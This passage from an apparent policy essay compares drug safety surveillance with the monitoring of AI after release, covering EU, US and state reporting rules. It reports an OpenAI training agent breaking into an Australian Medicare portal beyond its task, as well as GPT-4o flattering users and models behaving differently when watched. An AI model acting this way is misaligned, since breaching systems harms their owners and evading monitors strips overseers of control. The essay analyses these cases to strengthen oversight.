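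The delay may have harmed a great many people. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients by 80 million users, which gives about 1.3 million. This is probably far too high, because many users took the drug for much less time than the trial's participants did. A tenth of that estimate would still be 130,000 people.

### A changing product and unclear harms

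AI products differ from drugs in ways that sometimes help and sometimes hinder the detection of harm.

A rofecoxib tablet from 2004 was chemically the same as one from 1999, so researchers could combine five years of data. But Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Suppose a product normally causes one serious failure a week, and a new version doubles that. With the longer MaxSPRT design above, an alarm would take almost seven weeks on average. If the company changes the model every week, the faulty version will be replaced well before then. Analysts can combine data from several versions if the fault persists from one to the next, but they have to guess which versions share it.

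AI companies often have enough traffic to make up for this. If ChatGPT normally had 50 serious failures a week, the same test would detect a doubling in about a day. Drug regulators have far less data on a new drug.

That calculation assumes that someone recognizes each failure. A heart attack leaves evidence in blood tests and heart tracings, and hospitals record it under a standard code. In APPROVe, an outside committee confirmed each event without knowing which patients had taken the drug. A drug regulator who has found a heart attack knows that something bad happened and only has to work out why. No such standard exists for deciding whether an undone edit or an interruption reflects a failure by an AI model.

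Some possible harms from AI end in a diagnosis, such as the mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among ChatGPT users. These crises resemble the heart attacks linked to rofecoxib more than the bowel obstructions linked to RotaShield, because they are fairly common and have many causes. Suppose 20 people in every 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. Among 500 million users, that would be 100,000 people a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A reporter's list of about 50 cases can justify an investigation, but it can't show whether the rate has risen.

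To find out, researchers would need to know both who used the chatbot and who became ill. Hospitals rarely record whether patients use chatbots, and OpenAI doesn't record its users' hospital admissions. For drugs, researchers can link diagnoses to the prescriptions that pharmacies and insurers already record. Doing the same for chatbots would mean combining people's medical records with their conversations, which would intrude much more on their privacy.

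### Who holds the records and who can undo the harm

Doctors and insurers keep health records to treat patients and pay bills, not to judge a drug. Merck, for example, had no control over which heart attacks Californian hospitals recorded. For AI, the developer usually holds the closest equivalent and chooses what to log, how long to keep it and, unless the law requires otherwise, what to publish. Outsiders have only partial data, such as Vanik's Claude Code logs and the SWE-chat sessions, and none of it covers a known share of all users.

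AI companies could copy Sentinel's distributed design by running an agreed query on their own logs and releasing only the totals. But the organizations that answer Sentinel's queries do not sell the drugs being studied. An AI developer answering a query about its own model has a reason to interpret the query in its own favor, so an outsider would need to be able to check the result.

The developer's logs are better than health records in other respects. They show exactly which version a person used and when, while a prescription record shows only that a patient collected the tablets. They also include the number of sessions, whereas spontaneous drug reports don't include the number of people who took the drug. A company that receives 60 complaints about a model can therefore calculate the complaints per session, so it doesn't need the proportional reporting ratio. OpenAI could calculate this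 rate for each type of hardware during the Codex investigation. Publicity still distorts the rate, because it changes how many unhappy users complain.

The greatest advantage of software is that companies can randomize and reverse changes quickly. The VIGOR trial followed patients for a median of nine months, and people still argued about naproxen for years because the trial had used it as the comparison drug. An AI company can randomly assign millions of users to the old or new version in an afternoon. But random assignment helps only if the company also measures the right outcome. In OpenAI's randomized A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, users preferred the update. It would also be wrong for a company to keep giving people a version it believes is seriously dangerous just to measure the harm.

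Withdrawing a drug can leave patients without a substitute. After RotaShield's withdrawal, the United States had no rotavirus vaccine for more than six years, until February 2006. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. If leaving a real fault in place does ten times as much harm as a rollback, the company should roll back once the probability of a fault exceeds 10%, well before anyone could prove the fault. Regulators need stronger evidence before they remove a drug that many patients rely on.

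Rolling back a model protects future users but does not undo harm that has already happened, such as a user ending a relationship because a chatbot confirmed a conspiracy theory.

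## Post-market monitoring rules for AI systems

Post-market monitoring means checking a product after it goes on sale. As of December 2026, most such rules for AI require companies to report serious individual events, such as a death, but few require them to look for a gradual decline in performance. The broadest rule that requires this, Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, will probably have little effect before December 2027.

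### Medical devices and a sepsis alarm

A manufacturer that significantly changes medical software regulated by the FDA normally needs a new FDA review. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it every year. Its plan describes the changes, their risks, and the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release new versions without another review, as long as they stay within the plan.

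A plan like this covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the unchanged software starts to miss strokes, there is no new version to test.

The FDA also requires adverse-event reports. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the danger requires urgent action. But if software that normally misses ten strokes in 100 starts missing 13, the three extra misses look like the other ten, and a doctor who knows the software is imperfect may not report any of them.

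In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which metrics to use, how to detect drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance), and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties.

An older case shows how far a model's performance in a hospital can fall below its developer's figures. Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

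The main measure in the Michigan study was the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. The model raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays but caught only 33% of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more cases and cause more false alarms, but it would not change the 0.63.

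Timing may explain much of the gap. Including scores from the three hours after sepsis began raised the figure to 0.80. By then doctors may have ordered tests or antibiotics, and the model can use those orders as strong evidence of sepsis. A test that counts these late scores gives the model credit for detecting cases that doctors already know about.

The study does not show a regression, because the model may have been this weak from the first day. A single hospital would also struggle to detect one. Suppose the share of sepsis cases caught fell from 33% to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the hospital would need

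n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

sepsis cases before the change and as many after it. Michigan had about 240 a month, so each period would last more than 15 months. Twenty similar hospitals could collect that many cases in less than a month if someone pooled their records.

Case mix matters here too. The model correctly stayed silent for 83% of patients without sepsis. If sepsis became half as common, falling from 6.6% of stays to 3.3%, the share of flagged patients who had it would be

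(0.033 × 0.33) / (0.033 × 0.33 + 0.967 × 0.17) ≈ 6%,

half the original 12%, although the model had not changed.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to covering gradual decline. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. They must decide in advance how to measure the rise and over what period. The stroke software could trigger this duty without any single disastrous failure, provided someone recorded the extra misses as incidents.

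### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, the company that puts it on the market, to collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

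Article 72 lets providers choose what to measure and which baseline to use. A provider that compares each month only with the month before could miss a slow decline, just as Cursor could if it compared each version of Composer only with the last. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. A slow loss of accuracy is not a serious incident unless it leads to one of these harms.

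In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections of the AI Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, treats both as applicable since August 2, 2026 to AI in many regulated products. On this reading, the amendment brought monitoring of these products forward by a year. The original Act had delayed their classification "and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, while the new text delays only three named sections.

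| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Apply on paper since August 2, 2026 |
| Definition and requirements for Annex III systems | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Definition and requirements for Annex I systems | Apply from August 2, 2028 |

Even if the tracker is right, the two articles have little practical effect for now. A provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies, and that monitoring under Article 72 cannot check compliance with requirements that are not yet in force. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hiring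 program sold to private employers in December 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 72 for years, even if it gradually lost accuracy, because that is not a change of design.

### General-purpose models

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is usually not a high-risk system, but separate rules apply to the model behind it. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

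A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. Its deadline for a first report is two days for seriously disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. The Code also calls for monitoring after release, for example through user feedback and access for independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

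This monitoring concentrates on four severe risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A decline in the quality of a model's code would not fall under any of them. Flattering users might count as harmful manipulation, but a company could reasonably decide that ordinary flattery is not severe enough.

The July amendments also strengthened the AI Office. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the office can usually order access to the product, require the company to keep relevant data, and appoint independent auditors. If the company refuses, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office could use these powers to stop a company from deleting telemetry that investigators need. But it may use what it collects only to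 enforce the Act, and a product can get worse without violating the Act.

### The obstacles NIST recorded

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 72 for AI in general. The monitoring report by Rao and colleagues at the standards institute NIST imposes no duties, but it records what practitioners find difficult. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme and produced a list of obstacles for each of the six categories of monitoring.

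| Category | An obstacle in the NIST report | How it could hide a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Few reliable records of correct answers | A deleted edit does not show whether the code was wrong |
| Operations | Logs scattered across many machines | Nobody connects complaints with one group of servers |
| Human factors | Users ignore surveys or answer only when unhappy | The complaint rate depends on who replies |
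| Security | Models may behave differently when monitored | A test records better conduct than users get |
| Compliance | A complicated and changing set of laws | A company meets its paperwork duties and measures little else |
| Large-scale impacts | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people | No single case looks serious enough to report |

Participants also said monitoring lacks agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds", meaning the amount of change that should trigger a review. Without these, two companies could see the same decline and only one act on it.

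The report shows that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are, because it draws on selected papers and remarks from people who chose to attend the workshops. Its finding that companies underuse telemetry, for example, rests on a single quoted remark. Workshop participants also commented on human factors much more than the literature would suggest, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

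### State laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers injuries or deaths caused by loss of control of a model or by stolen model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

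New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows companies only 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a company to report that its model now lies twice as often, unless the change leads to such an incident.

Federal policy relies on voluntary promises. A June executive order set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for national security risks, lasting up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). This vetting happens too early to detect regressions after deployment. The administration kept the details confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked it to publish them.

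On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan centers on independent audits and internal controls. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

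Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to each form a safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are meant to check them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor with access to a company's logs could look for gradual regressions, but the published deadlines include no commitment to grant that access.

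### Two incidents and the reporting thresholds

Two incidents show what the rules would catch. One was the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and the other involved an OpenAI agent that was not on the market.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

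OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
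| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days later.

Most of the rules above did not exist in April 2025, and many of them do not cover Australian incidents. The next table shows what would happen if both incidents occurred where each rule applies, with all the rules in force. In every case OpenAI would have to make the report.

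| Rule | Deadline | GPT-4o update | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | No, because ChatGPT is not sold as a medical device | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Two to 15 days | No, unless the system counts as high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| EU Code of Practice | Two to 15 days | Only if OpenAI links it to serious harm | Possibly, within five days |
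| California | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No | Probably not, since nobody was injured and the breach was far from a catastrophe |
| New York | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
| White House accord | None | No duty to report | No duty to report |

The GPT-4o update comes closest to a reporting threshold under the Code. If a user had a mental health crisis and OpenAI thought the model had probably contributed, the company would have 15 days to report that one case. But OpenAI might never hear about the crisis, and it would not have to report that the model had become more flattering, a change that affected hundreds of millions of people.

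OpenAI's duty to report the Medicare breach depends on whether the Code's duties cover an unreleased model. The AI Act excludes research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent that ends up on a live government website during training fits neither description well. If the duty applied and OpenAI first learned of the breach on August 12, it would have had to report by August 17, which was 24 days before it wrote to the agency.

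A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts to run only when the company knows about the breach. No customer was using the agent, so nobody could complain. OpenAI found the breach by searching records of what its agents had done, and a similar search in June might have found it within days. A duty to search the records regularly would therefore have helped more than a shorter deadline.

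### Regular rates, outside researchers and an independent body

One proposal is for companies to regularly publish rates such as the number of flattering or dishonest replies per 100,000. OpenAI has published such figures for some GPT-5 models, but a company that chooses when to publish can stop when the numbers get worse.

The reporting period matters. Suppose 9% of replies are normally sycophantic, and a faulty update raises this to 12% for four days. The average for a 91-day quarter would be

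(87 × 9% + 4 × 12%) / 91 ≈ 9.1%,

which hides the fault. Separate figures for each version would show 9% and 12%. The company would also have to use the same definition and the same grader for both versions, and say how many replies it had checked. A rule could then require it to notify a regulator when a rate rises by, say, a quarter from a fixed baseline. Such a rule would catch both the sudden jump and a slow climb from 9% to 12% over a year.

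Published rates cover only what someone thought to measure. Outside researchers could measure other things, such as whether a model has become worse in Welsh or more flattering to teenagers. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent because it lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave three outside groups a version of this access, but the company could end such a program at any time. Research is also slow, so a year-long study cannot stop a faulty update, though it can check whether the company reported its rates honestly.

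An independent reporting body could collect complaints about every company's models. NASA has done this for aviation since 1976, collecting confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who see the lack of a central body for reporting AI flaws as a gap. A similar body for AI could have noticed in April 2025 that thousands of unconnected people were objecting to the same flattery. Its complaint counts would still be sensitive to publicity, and it would need session counts from the companies.

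The three proposals could complement each other. Published rates would show gradual changes, complaints would identify faults that nobody measures, and researchers could check both. None of them would have revealed the Medicare breach unless the rates also covered agents in training, which suggests that disclosure should depend on which systems a model can access and not only on whether it is for sale.

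### Objections to mandatory monitoring

Companies object that monitoring exposes users. Rao and colleagues reviewed literature reporting that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that the times and details in an incident report can identify someone even without a name. This is a strong argument against handing over conversations but a much weaker one against publishing totals, especially with added noise. Rare harms in small groups would then be hard to see, but an auditor could look for them by examining a few cases on the company's premises without taking copies.

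Trade secrets are another concern. Publishing a model's rate of dishonest replies would not reveal how the company trained it, but rivals could learn a lot about the company's business from the number of sessions for each product and country. A regulator could see the exact counts and publish only rates with margins of error. A bad rate is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing, though companies would still dislike publishing it.

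Workshop participants also mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring". The cost depends heavily on the method. With Anthropic's tool Clio, processing 100,000 conversations a week would have cost about $2,500 a year at the 2024 price. Long agent sessions cost more to process, and staff who investigate the results cost far more than either. A large developer can easily afford this, but a hospital or a small company may not be able to. That is a reason to place the duty on the provider, as Article 72 does, and to let smaller firms share an auditor.

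The most serious objection to reporting duties is that they give companies a reason not to look for breaches. A company that reviews billions of its agents' runs gets bad publicity for the breaches it reports, while one that never reviews them has nothing to report. Participants in the NIST workshops noted the "lack of incentives to report incidents". Rules can reduce this problem by requiring companies to review their agents' records and by treating prompt reports of accidental faults leniently, as in aviation.

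A company can also publish a lower rate of misconduct because its monitor misses more of it. Suppose one company's model misbehaves in 10 replies per 100,000 and its monitor catches 90% of them, while a rival's model misbehaves in 20 and its monitor catches 30%. The first company would report nine cases and the rival six, so the rival's model would look better even though it misbehaves twice as often. An auditor could correct for this by adding known examples of misconduct to both companies' data and counting how many each monitor finds. Dividing each company's reported cases by the share its monitor found, after allowing for false alarms, would recover the true rates of 10 and 20.
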